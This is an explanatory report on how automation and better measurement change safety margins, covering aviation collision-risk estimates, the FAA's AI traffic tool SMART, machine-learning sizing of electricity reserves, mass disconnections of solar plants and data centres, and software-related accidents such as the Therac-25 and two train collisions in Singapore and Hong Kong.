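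Better surveillance can make human errors less dangerous without making people more careful. At the boundary between Mumbai and Muscat, reported deviations fell from 132 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and the estimated risk fell from 1.09 to 0.04. India had extended its surveillance coverage with satellite ADS-B. Between Incheon and Shanghai, controllers reported 86 deviations in 2025. The receiving controllers noticed every one before the aircraft entered their airspace, so the monitors counted no operational risk from them.

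### What years without a collision prove

No aircraft had an accident in the North Atlantic's high-level airspace in 2024, when the estimated vertical risk was 33.1 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Aircraft flew about 2.25 million hours there that year. If that estimate was right, only about 0.07 fatal accidents would be expected, and a year without one was over 90% likely. ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026), a presentation by the region's safety group, describes the airspace as "operationally sound" while reporting that it missed 7 of its 11 safety indicators.

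A longer record without accidents puts a lower upper bound on the accident rate, but the bound falls slowly. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n hours without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5 per billion hours, a regulator would need about 3 ÷ 0.000000005, or 600 million, hours without an accident.

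The North Atlantic would take about 270 years to reach that many flight hours at its 2024 traffic level. The Asia-Pacific region, where aircraft flew 15.8 million hours in the monitored airspace in 2025, would take 38 years. One clean year there shows only that the rate is probably below 190 per billion hours, which is 38 times the target.

Regulators could reach 600 million hours sooner by pooling records from around the world and from earlier decades. But the result would be an average across places whose estimated risks differ by a factor of 20 or more, and across aircraft with very different equipment. That average could be very low even if the risk over one ocean was well above its target.

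Flight hours also overstate experience with failures that affect many aircraft at once. Suppose a solar storm disrupts satellite navigation over a whole ocean once every 20 years on average. Two years of flying have about a 10% chance of including such a storm, whether aircraft log 6 million hours in that time or 600 million. Flying more aircraft provides more evidence about the reliability of each one's altimeter, but not about the satellites they all share.

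### What reports of deviations miss

Investigators can collect height deviations without the long wait, since Asia and the Pacific together recorded 960 of them in 2025. They also study near misses, including cases in which a collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb or descend. These events are common enough for investigators to see where controllers need a better link or a simpler procedure.

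Height and position errors enter the statistics only if somebody reports them. South Korea filed one report for every 2,092 flight hours in 2025, and Southeast Asia one for every 46,259. Flying in South Korea is unlikely to have been 22 times as error-prone as flying in Southeast Asia. A working paper for ICAO found the collision risk in the Middle East to be well below target, but with limited confidence because several states reported poorly.

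A rise in reported height deviations can mean that more occurred or that more were reported, and a control centre that stopped reporting its mistakes would appear to become safer. Around Australia, reported deviations rose from 71 in 2024 to 123 in 2025, and the estimated risk more than doubled, from 0.92 to 2.24. ICAO's regional summary, which counts frequent reporting as a good sign, said that the area's reporting rate had "significantly improved". Risk and reporting may both have increased.

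Some height errors go unreported because pilots and controllers cannot see them, so a lack of reports does not show that aircraft are flying at the right height. A faulty altimeter system can show the pilot the assigned height while the aircraft flies hundreds of feet above or below it. The controller's screen and the collision-avoidance equipment rely on the same measurement, so they do not reveal the error. Monitoring agencies look for these errors by measuring aircraft heights independently. Between 2016 and 2026, the agencies for the Pacific and North America identified 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors.

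Risk is also harder to estimate when one failure moves many aircraft at once. The operational risk calculation estimates how likely one aircraft at the wrong height is to meet another that is where it should be. If interference misled 50 aircraft together, adding up 50 separate deviations could give a badly wrong result, because their neighbours would be out of place too and controllers would have less attention for each. Asia-Pacific monitors created a separate category for satellite-navigation interference in July 2025, according to ICAO (2025). That will help them count such events, though Patrick notes that crews have been reluctant to report them.

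### When better navigation makes a collision more likely

Precise navigation prevents aircraft from straying into one another's paths, but it also makes two aircraft more likely to collide if a mistake has already put them on the same path.

Suppose two aircraft are wrongly at the same height on the same track, and they collide if their centres pass within 30 m of each other sideways. Each aircraft's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, so the sideways distance between them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With older equipment and a σ of 1,000 m, the chance that they pass within 30 m is about 1.7%. With satellite navigation and a σ of 50 m, it is about 33%. The better equipment makes the same human error almost 20 times as likely to end in a collision.

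A collision over Brazil on 29 September 2006 shows the danger. Gol flight 1907, a Boeing 737 flying south-east from Manaus, met a Legacy 600 business jet coming the other way at 37,000 feet. The jet's wingtip cut off part of the airliner's left wing. All 154 people on the 737 died, while the seven on the jet survived an emergency landing. The wings would have cleared each other if the aircraft's centrelines had been more than about 28 m apart, so a slightly larger navigation error by either aircraft would probably have prevented the collision.

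Several safeguards had already failed. The jet's flight plan called for it to descend from 37,000 to 36,000 feet at Brasília, then climb to 38,000 feet before reaching the point where the collision happened. But the crew had understood their clearance to mean 37,000 feet all the way. As the jet passed Brasília, the controllers' display automatically changed its assigned height to 36,000 feet, though nobody had told the crew to descend. Soon afterwards the jet stopped transmitting from its transponder, which reports its height to controllers and makes it visible to other aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, so neither crew received a warning. Controllers had almost an hour left to resolve the problem but failed to do so.

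Poor navigation reduced collision risk by scattering aircraft sideways, although nobody designed it as a safety barrier and the separation minimum did not include it. The collision-risk model accounts for it in p_y, the chance that two aircraft overlap sideways. An analyst who kept using an old value of p_y after airlines had installed satellite navigation would underestimate the risk of every height error.

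The proposed remedy was to put some of the scatter back. Under the strategic lateral offset procedure, which pilots were already using over the North Atlantic in 2006, they deliberately fly up to 2 nm to the right of their track. If each pilot chose at random from 21 offsets, spaced 0.1 nm apart from 0 to 2 nm, and σ were 50 m, two aircraft on the same track in the same direction would pass within 30 m of each other about 1.7% of the time, as they did with the old equipment. For aircraft meeting head-on, as over Brazil, the chance would fall to about 0.08%, because each moves to its own right and so away from the other.

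Monitoring estimates also suggest that offsets reduce vertical risk. For routes between Europe and South America, ICAO's *SATMA Activities 2025* gives a vertical risk of 0.31 per billion flight hours without offsets and 0.14 with them. Sideways risk rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23, presumably because an offset brings an aircraft closer to the next track. For the North Atlantic in 2019, OPSGROUP, a website for pilots, relayed an estimate that offsets could cut vertical risk by 77%. These figures are model outputs, not counts of collisions avoided, and they depend on pilots using different offsets. If software gave every aircraft the same "best" offset, those flying in the same direction would all follow one line again.

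Greater precision has also prompted proposals to reduce vertical separation. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* examined whether aircraft could fly only 500 feet apart vertically if they measured height by satellite instead of air pressure. The study found that this could in theory meet the safety target, by a small margin. But measuring height by air pressure, as aircraft do now, doesn't depend on satellites. Under the proposal, interference with satellite signals could disrupt measurements of height as well as horizontal position.

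The vertical gap also protects against wake turbulence, which the collision model leaves out. Wake turbulence is spinning air that trails from an aircraft's wings, sinks, and can roll an aircraft flying below. Bauer and Koloschin (2025) therefore assessed this hazard separately for the 500-foot proposal in *Analysis of the wake vortex encounter risk under reduced vertical separation enabled*.

### AI in American air traffic management

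On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) for flights at three airports around Washington. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and suggest other routes or departure times.

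According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington review suggestions and send them to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the control facilities concerned. Managers there decide whether to use them. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

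The FAA has announced no change to any separation minimum with SMART. The main change to its separation rules in 2026 made them stricter and was unrelated to AI. In March the agency stopped controllers from using visual separation, in which people keep aircraft apart by sight, when helicopters cross the paths of arriving or departing aircraft in busy airspace. The FAA's *Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026) makes the ban permanent from 24 December.

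SMART could still affect how much protection the existing distances give. In the collision-risk model, risk rises in proportion to occupancy, so fitting twice as many aircraft into the same airspace doubles the estimated risk even if the minimum distances stay the same. One of SMART's aims is to increase capacity. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, said flights could now go ahead where the older system would often have ruled them out, because the weather information was better (Hurt, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*). This uses airspace that was safe all along if the forecasts are right, but if one is wrong, a single system may have sent many flights towards the same storm.

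SMART can also reduce risk by spreading traffic out before it builds up. The published results are about efficiency. By 10 November the tool had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is far too few flights to learn anything about collisions.

The main safeguard is that people can refuse a suggestion. Delta Air Lines told Hurt that Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations on 4 November. The figure does not show whether the managers checked each one carefully or were right to refuse the other eight. The British regulator, the CAA, warned in *ATM Automation* (2016) that people who rely on automation for routine work may fail to notice when it goes wrong, and that a system that only gives advice can become "a decision maker by proxy" as workload and trust increase.

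In October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about testing, training and a planned 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the agency announced it was expanding the tool to all 22 of the country's en route control centres. Pope (2026) noted in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* that the announcement did not address the questions about safety testing and staff training.

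## Electricity reserves: forecasts and simultaneous disconnections

Grid operators get feedback far faster than air traffic regulators. They measure the gap between electricity supply and demand around the clock, and a record with one entry every 15 minutes grows by about 35,000 entries a year. Software can use such a record to estimate how much spare capacity a grid needs each day, so the operator can hold less on days that look safe. But the record mostly contains ordinary errors, and some of the largest recent losses came from many separate devices disconnecting at once.

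### What the reserve covers

If a power station suddenly stops, the remaining generators slow down slightly, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 Hz in North America or 50 Hz in Europe. Automatic controls stop the fall within seconds, and the operator then uses its operating reserve to restore the frequency. If the loss is much larger than the grid can absorb, relays cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Operators also need downward reserve, the ability to reduce generation quickly when there is too much power.

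The traditional reserve has two parts. One covers the largest single loss, usually the biggest power station. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, North America's grid reliability authority, calls this the "most severe single contingency". The other part covers forecast errors. According to *Dynamic Dimensioning of the FRR Needs* (2017) from Elia, Belgium's grid operator, Elia used to combine the two by adding up the risks from past imbalances, errors in forecasting new wind and solar plants, and power station breakdowns. It did this once a year and fixed the reserve for the whole of the next year. The upward reserve could never be smaller than the output of the largest nuclear unit, about 1,000 MW.

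Only a small part of this reserve exists because of human error. Elia currently assumes that a nuclear unit breaks down 1.6 times a year and a combined-cycle gas plant 5.2 times, regardless of who schedules them. The allowance for forecast errors covers misjudgements by the people who predict demand and plan generation, but also weather that nobody could have predicted and differences between supply and demand that arose because companies could not trade electricity in 15-minute blocks. Better forecasting software reduces some of these errors but does not prevent breakdowns.

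### How Elia sizes its reserve each day

Elia has since replaced the yearly calculation with a daily one. Elia (2024) sets out the method in its *LFC block operational agreement*. Before 7 a.m. each day, Elia takes these steps for the following day:

1. It collects two years of 15-minute imbalance records, about 70,000 in all. It removes periods affected by the breakdown of a large plant, exceptional events and faulty data.
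2. It describes each quarter-hour of the next day by eight features, including the time, the temperature, and the forecasts for wind, sun and demand.
3. It looks for similar conditions in the past. One algorithm sorts the records into 15 groups and picks the group that fits best, while another picks the 3,500 most similar records. Elia combines the two selections to estimate how large the imbalance might be.
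4. It separately estimates the risk of losing a power station larger than 50 MW or the cable to Britain, using past breakdown rates and the next day's schedule.
5. It combines the two risks and finds the upward reserve that would cover 99.0% of shortages and the downward reserve that would cover 99.0% of surpluses.
6. It raises either figure if necessary, so that the reserve covers the largest single loss and would have covered past imbalances 99.0% of the time. This last check includes the periods removed in the first step.
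7. It applies the highest quarter-hour figure in each four-hour block to the whole block.

If the software fails, Elia switches to simpler versions of the calculation, ending with a fixed value that it updates monthly.

Before adopting daily sizing, Elia simulated three versions of it for 2020 and compared them with the yearly method. The first was based only on which plants and cables would be running. The other two each used one of the machine-learning methods in step 3.

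| Method | Average cut in upward reserve | Average cut in downward reserve | Gap between highest and lowest upward reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and cable schedules only | 31 MW | 15 MW | 54 MW |
| Groups of similar records | 53 MW | 46 MW | 346 MW |
| Most similar records | 64 MW | 46 MW | 408 MW |

The average cuts are small. 64 MW is at most about 6% of the old upward reserve, which had to cover the loss of a nuclear unit of about 1,000 MW. Elia estimated that the machine-learning methods would save 2.5 to 3 million euros a year. The last column, which shows how far the reserve moves with conditions, matters more. In the simulation, the machine-learning methods raised the reserve on risky days, when the fixed amount had been too small, and lowered it on safe ones. This is an improvement if the software recognises the risky days, but a simulation cannot show how well it has done so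 in operation.

Lowering the coverage target could have a larger effect than the algorithms. The 2017 study aimed to cover 99.9% of expected imbalances, which it described as generally accepted practice. The 2024 agreement uses 99.0%, in line with the European rule for past imbalances. By itself, this change raises the time when the reserve would not fully cover imbalances from about 9 hours a year to about 88. The real figure should be lower because steps 6 and 7 often raise the reserve, and a shortfall would not necessarily cause a blackout because Belgium can draw on its neighbours. However, *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026*, which covers a related calculation for the Nordic countries, uses 99.5% and warns that thresholds of 99% or less "consistently threaten operational security limits".

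Elia has also considered paying for less reserve in advance. Some companies offer spare capacity on the day without a contract. Elia's *Study on procurement strategies for a dynamic calculation of FRR means* (2022) reported that software could predict an average of 500 MW of upward capacity from these offers and from sharing with other grid operators. Elia recommended checking the predictions again and waiting until at least 2027 before buying less in advance. If the forecasts of need and supply relied on the same weather forecast, an error in it could make the need look too small and the supply too large.

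### Solar plants that stopped together

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt power line. Protective equipment cleared it in about 42 milliseconds, as intended. Solar plants over a wide area stopped delivering a total of 1,178 MW, although the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid.

The cause lay in their inverters, which turn direct current from solar panels into alternating current. The short circuit briefly distorted the grid's voltage, and one model of inverter calculated from the distorted signal that the frequency had fallen to 57 Hz or below. The lowest frequency on the grid was actually 59.867 Hz. Those inverters disconnected almost at once, removing about 700 MW. Another 450 MW or so was lost because inverters paused when the voltage dropped below 90% of normal, as most installed inverters were set to do.

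NERC's own standard had contributed to the false alarm. It required plants to stay connected within certain limits and listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or less. Manufacturers thought this meant plants had to disconnect at those frequencies, but NERC had meant only to allow it.

The frequency recovered in about seven minutes. But in simulations, a single fault could lower the voltage enough to affect about 7,200 MW of solar capacity, six times the amount lost that day. The inverter manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed to add a five-second delay before disconnection for low frequency. NERC also recommended that inverters that pause return to their previous output within five seconds, instead of the roughly two minutes they had taken. The delay required a change of settings, but another manufacturer reported that 40% of its installed inverters would need major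 modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage.

NERC's guidance was voluntary, and many plant owners did not follow it. On 9 May 2021, a faulty surge arrester caused a short circuit at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas. According to NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), the gas plant lost 192 MW, while solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW and wind plants lost 36 MW, for a total of 1,340 MW. The solar plants failed in different ways. Some inverters could no longer track the grid's alternating current, some reacted to brief high voltage, and others paused as inverters had in California.

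Again, the plants disconnected together partly because of how their owners had applied NERC's standard. Many had set their protection to match the standard's limits rather than what their equipment could withstand, and several could not say what the settings protected. Auditors checked the owners' documents but not how the plants behaved during a fault. NERC and Texas RE called for a comprehensive standard on *ride-through*, meaning the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

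A larger disturbance near Odessa in 2022 removed 2,555 MW of solar and conventional generation, according to Developments Today. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more in 2024, including one that removed 1,046 MW. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approved a mandatory ride-through standard for such plants in July 2025, almost nine years after the Blue Cut fire.

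### Data centres that left the grid

Customers can also disconnect at the same time. NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) examined a fault on 10 July 2024 on a 230-kilovolt line in a part of Virginia with many data centres. After a lightning arrester failed, automatic equipment tried three times from each end to switch the line back on. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

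Many of the data centres used a control that counts such dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the control switches the site to its own batteries and generators, and the site stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disappeared at that moment. The total loss reached about 1,500 MW.

Many faults clear by themselves, so it is sensible to try switching a line back on. Switching to backup power protects the computers at each site, but it caused trouble when many sites did it at once, as stopping did for Baidu's taxis in Wuhan. A contributed article in POWER Magazine attributes the problem to companies copying the same designs from one campus to the next.

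The grid now had too much power, so more upward reserve would not have helped. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but the voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off voltage-supporting equipment.

A much larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) put it at about 3,800 MW, the largest that the regional grid operator, PJM, had experienced. According to the American Public Power Association, the first 2,970 MW to disconnect raised the voltage, which led more data centres to disconnect. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

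There was still no binding rule. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC had recommended better models, monitoring and controlled reconnection, and asked whether its standards should cover large customers. Six days before the second Virginia event, FERC told NERC to write standards for data centres and other computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft covers sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

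### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report the following March. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, and rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections in Spain. ENTSO-E does not list a shortage of operating reserve among the main causes.

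The voltage rose quickly, and power plants disconnected one after another. When the voltage is too high, a generator's automatic protection may disconnect it to prevent damage. If that generator was helping to hold the voltage down, its loss pushes the voltage higher and more generators disconnect. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* noted that inverter protection had also disconnected rooftop solar panels. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied wrongdoing.

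According to Digital Substation, the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the last minutes because too few instruments had recorded them. A record of 15-minute imbalances like Elia's would have helped even less, because it averages out swings that last only seconds.

### Why past errors can make a reserve too small

The inverters and data centres in the American events followed fixed settings, not AI decisions. The events matter for AI-based reserve sizing because a calculation based on past imbalances can easily miss simultaneous disconnections like these.

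Like a short screening trial, a two-year record will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten years. Even if the record contains one, the calculated reserve may hardly change, however many megawatts were lost. Two years contain about 70,000 quarter-hours, so a reserve that covers 99.0% of them leaves out the worst 700, and a disconnection that lasts an hour accounts for only four of those.

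Elia's separate calculation for breakdowns does not fill this gap. It covers only the cable to Britain and generating units larger than 50 MW, using a breakdown rate for each type. Suppose a country has 1,000 solar sites of 5 MW, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, then more than 99.8% of the time, at most 100 MW will be missing. But if they all share a setting that disconnects them during the same fault, 5,000 MW can be lost at once. The shared setting may not show up in the data until that fault occurs.

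A reserve large enough to replace a nuclear unit gives some protection against simultaneous disconnections, because it can replace 1,000 MW of lost solar power just as well, even if nobody predicted the cause. But Elia's 2017 study found that closing Belgium's nuclear plants would reduce the average need for upward reserve, because large breakdowns would be less likely. If solar plants with shared settings replaced them, the reserve could shrink while simultaneous disconnections became more likely.

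The study also criticised the old yearly method because a few extreme imbalances in one unusual week could raise the reserve for the whole next year. The daily method raises it only when similar conditions return. This avoids holding unnecessary reserve if those conditions explain the imbalances, but if the cause was a software fault that could recur in any weather, the reserve may be too low when it does.

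### Whether a larger reserve would help

At the prices implied by Elia's estimate, another 1,000 MW of reserve would cost at least 20 million euros a year, or about two euros for each person in Belgium. The true cost would probably be higher, because Elia would have to accept more expensive offers. That might still be reasonable for protection against a blackout, but only if the reserve could respond to the failure in question.

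Reserve often could not stop simultaneous disconnections. Elia's agreement sets activation times of 5 minutes for automatic reserve and 12.5 minutes for manual reserve, which is too slow to stop a chain of disconnections that takes seconds. More generating capacity also does not correct high voltage, which requires equipment near the problem that can hold the voltage down. A distant power station can help restore the frequency of the whole grid but not the voltage in one region.

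For the solar plants and data centres, it makes more sense to change the settings that caused them to disconnect. But old equipment may need replacing, and a new setting used at many sites could introduce another shared mistake. NERC and Texas RE argued that detailed simulations before the solar plants joined the grid should have revealed all the problems found at Odessa and in earlier disturbances. Such simulations were not common practice, and once owners had signed their connection agreements, grid operators had little power to make them fix anything.

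## Accident investigations after software took over a safeguard

The solar plants and data centres disconnected when they should have stayed on the grid. Software can also fail by letting a dangerous action go ahead. Investigators have traced how this happened in a radiotherapy machine in the 1980s and on two city railways in the 2010s. In each case, engineers had given software a job that separate equipment used to do.

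### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that this treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken the beam or spread it out.

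An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer to keep the beam off unless the right parts were in place. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied largely on software instead. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct the accidents that followed.

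AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, apparently counting only hardware faults.

AECL installed 11 of the machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

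| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Unknown, probably software |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but less than in 1987 | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Software missed a correction to the prescription |
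| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's test | The same fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | A different software fault |

In the accidents at Tyler, the operator made a common slip, typing "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and moved the cursor back up to correct it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made the software overlook most changes during that time. If the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings, even though the screen showed the corrected prescription. A beginner would probably have typed too slowly to trigger the fault, and the hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the fault caused an injury.

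The strong beam also overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. In the March accident, the machine displayed a dose of 6 units out of 202 and the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and had no working video or audio link to the treatment room. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

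### What the old interlocks had hidden

The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, because AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's code in the newer machine. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that a Therac-20's fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger found that some of the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the fault. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the only visible result was the nuisance of blown fuses and tripped breakers.

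The Therac-20's safe record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, and it did not support using the software alone. AECL could have taken the tripped fuses as a warning, but its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared these routines. Before removing an interlock, engineers can count how often it operates and find out why. If it has never operated, they learn less, because the fault it protects against may be rare.

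AECL also placed too much trust in its repairs. After the Hamilton overdose, it suspected a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position, though its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design and told hospitals that the new one was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yakima's machine received the change in September 1985. When a patient there developed a striped burn that December, staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure, and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

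In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for a separate device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time. In the second Yakima accident, the beam came on while the turntable was positioned for the light that staff use to aim the machine. The software fault was unrelated to the one at Tyler, but an AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler, which were not yet installed, would have prevented the accident. A circuit that cuts off an excessive pulse works regardless of which programming error caused the pulse.

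The final repairs included such a circuit and a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position. A consultant who inspected the code for beam scanning and energy selection found no errors that would cause a failure, but could not express high confidence in the code. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer for both functions. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote that nobody could be certain that every dangerous software problem had been found, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe anyway.

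### From fixed sections to a moving zone

Traditional railway signalling divides a line into fixed sections and lets only one train into each at a time. An electric current usually runs through the rails of a section, and a train's wheels short-circuit it, which shows that the section is occupied. On Singapore's East-West Line, each of these circuits was about 200 metres long, according to *CBTC Implementation Part 2 Train Collision*, an account by the enthusiast site Land Transport Guru that draws on official findings.

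This method wastes space because a train blocks a whole section even when only its last wheels are still in it. Under a newer method, communications-based train control, each train radios its position and speed to a computer. The computer calculates a protected zone that moves with the train, and sends the train behind a limit on how far it may go.

Suppose a train travelling at 60 km/h needs 140 m to stop, plus a 50 m reserve. With a moving zone, it can follow 190 m behind the train in front. With fixed 200 m sections, it must be able to stop before the start of the occupied section, which may be almost 200 m behind the front train's tail, so it may have to stay almost 390 m back. The train covers the extra 200 m in 12 seconds. If station stops and other delays otherwise keep trains two minutes apart, saving 12 seconds raises capacity from 30 to 33 trains an hour. Lines with longer sections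 gain more. Officials in Singapore said the minimum distance under the new signalling ranged from 10 to 50 m depending on speed, according to *Software glitch caused second train to misjudge distance*. These figures presumably leave out braking distance, since a train at full speed could not stop within 50 m.

Both methods normally assume that the train in front could stop dead, so they are more cautious than the following-distance formula for cars. The space that the moving zone saves was needed mainly because the exact position of a train within a section was unknown, and little of it was there for slow drivers. But detecting trains through the rails works even if a train's radio is dead. The newer method needs a special rule for trains that stop reporting, and in Singapore that rule failed.

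### Joo Koon, 2017

In November 2017, the western end of the East-West Line used new signalling made by the French company Thales, and the rest still used the old fixed sections. Westbound trains changed over at Pioneer station. East of Pioneer, the new system also ran in the background to collect data, without controlling any trains. The collision on 15 November followed these steps:

1. A train left its depot at 5:38 a.m. with a fault that stopped it communicating with the new system. The system responded as intended, by placing a substitute protected zone around it.
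2. The train crossed a set of points, the movable rails that send trains from one track to another. Engineers had not finished converting these points, and the background software registered them as permanently in motion. It had no rule for this and failed to carry the zone across.
3. The old signalling kept the train safe for the next two hours or more. The driver could not see the new system's instruments on this part of the line.
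4. At Pioneer the train switched to the new signalling, and the driver reported a problem. The control centre sent it on to the next station, Joo Koon, at no more than 18 km/h, to let its passengers off.
5. At Joo Koon the driver opened the platform doors by hand, which closed the track to other trains. A second train, with 517 passengers, stopped 36 m away.
6. The driver closed the doors in order to leave, which reopened the track. The computer had no protected zone for the train at the platform, so the second train moved forward automatically and hit it ten seconds later at about 16 km/h.

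Land Transport Guru lists 38 people as injured, while *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) gives 37. All the injured left hospital within a week.

Thales had not anticipated this sequence. Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, said that neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that a train could lose its zone. Their training had taught them that at least one zone would always remain, the same mistaken assumption that was built into the software. If the second driver had known otherwise, he could have switched to manual control or pressed the emergency stop button while his train was waiting.

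Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents result from gaps in the software's requirements, such as a situation the designers left out, and that coding errors like the Therac-25's are a less common cause. The Joo Koon accident fits the more common pattern.

Mixing old and new signalling was part of the cause. In his written reply, Khaw attributed the unusual conditions to running two systems on one line. The day before the collision, Thales had for the first time connected the background system to the one controlling trains. According to Land Transport Guru, a new zone would have formed around the faulty train if the two had stayed separate. Later tests showed that the new system would have carried the zone across the points if it had been in full control there. The accident is therefore stronger evidence about the dangers of changing from one system to another than about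 moving zones in general. But a railway that converts a working line in stages has to run both systems for a time. The old signalling, like the Therac-20's interlocks, had hidden a fault for as long as it protected against it.

The short distance between the trains left little time to react. At 18 km/h, a train takes 40 seconds to cover 200 m, the length of one of the old track circuits, and in that time a driver might well have noticed the stationary train ahead. The new system had automatically limited the second train to 18 km/h because of the problem ahead. At the normal speed of 60 km/h, it would have hit with about 14 times as much energy. The limit made the collision less severe even though nobody had foreseen how the zone could disappear.

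Thales finished converting the points the next day and later corrected the software. The authorities kept the two parts of the line separate while they converted the rest, and the new signalling took over completely in May 2018.

### The Tsuen Wan Line, 2019

Thales technology was also part of a new signalling system that the Hong Kong railway operator MTR was testing at night, without passengers. At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station on a crossover, a track that connects two main lines. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by EMSD, Hong Kong's railway safety regulator, traced the collision to a standby computer.

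The system had three computers for each part of the line:

- Computer A normally controlled the trains.
- Computer B kept an up-to-date copy of A's data, ready to take over if A failed.
- Computer C stood in another station with its own power supply, ready to take over if both A and B failed.

Signalling systems usually have only two computers. MTR had asked for C so that it could restore service quickly after a double failure.

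A, B and C all ran the same software, and at first C received all the data that A and B had. Corrupted data that stopped A and B could therefore also stop C, which is a common-cause failure. In July 2017 the contractor, a joint venture of Thales and Alstom, changed the software so that C no longer received six kinds of data. One of these was used to keep two trains from entering the same crossover. C was supposed to rebuild the missing crossover data from trackside equipment and its own database, but the routine for doing so never ran because of a programming error.

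On the night of the collision, MTR ran 34 trains to simulate the rush hour and switched off A and B. C took over, all the trains stopped as planned, and a controller began restarting them one by one. C then gave two trains conflicting routes. One driver saw the other train and pressed the emergency button, but it was too late to stop. His train was travelling at 19 km/h and the other at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

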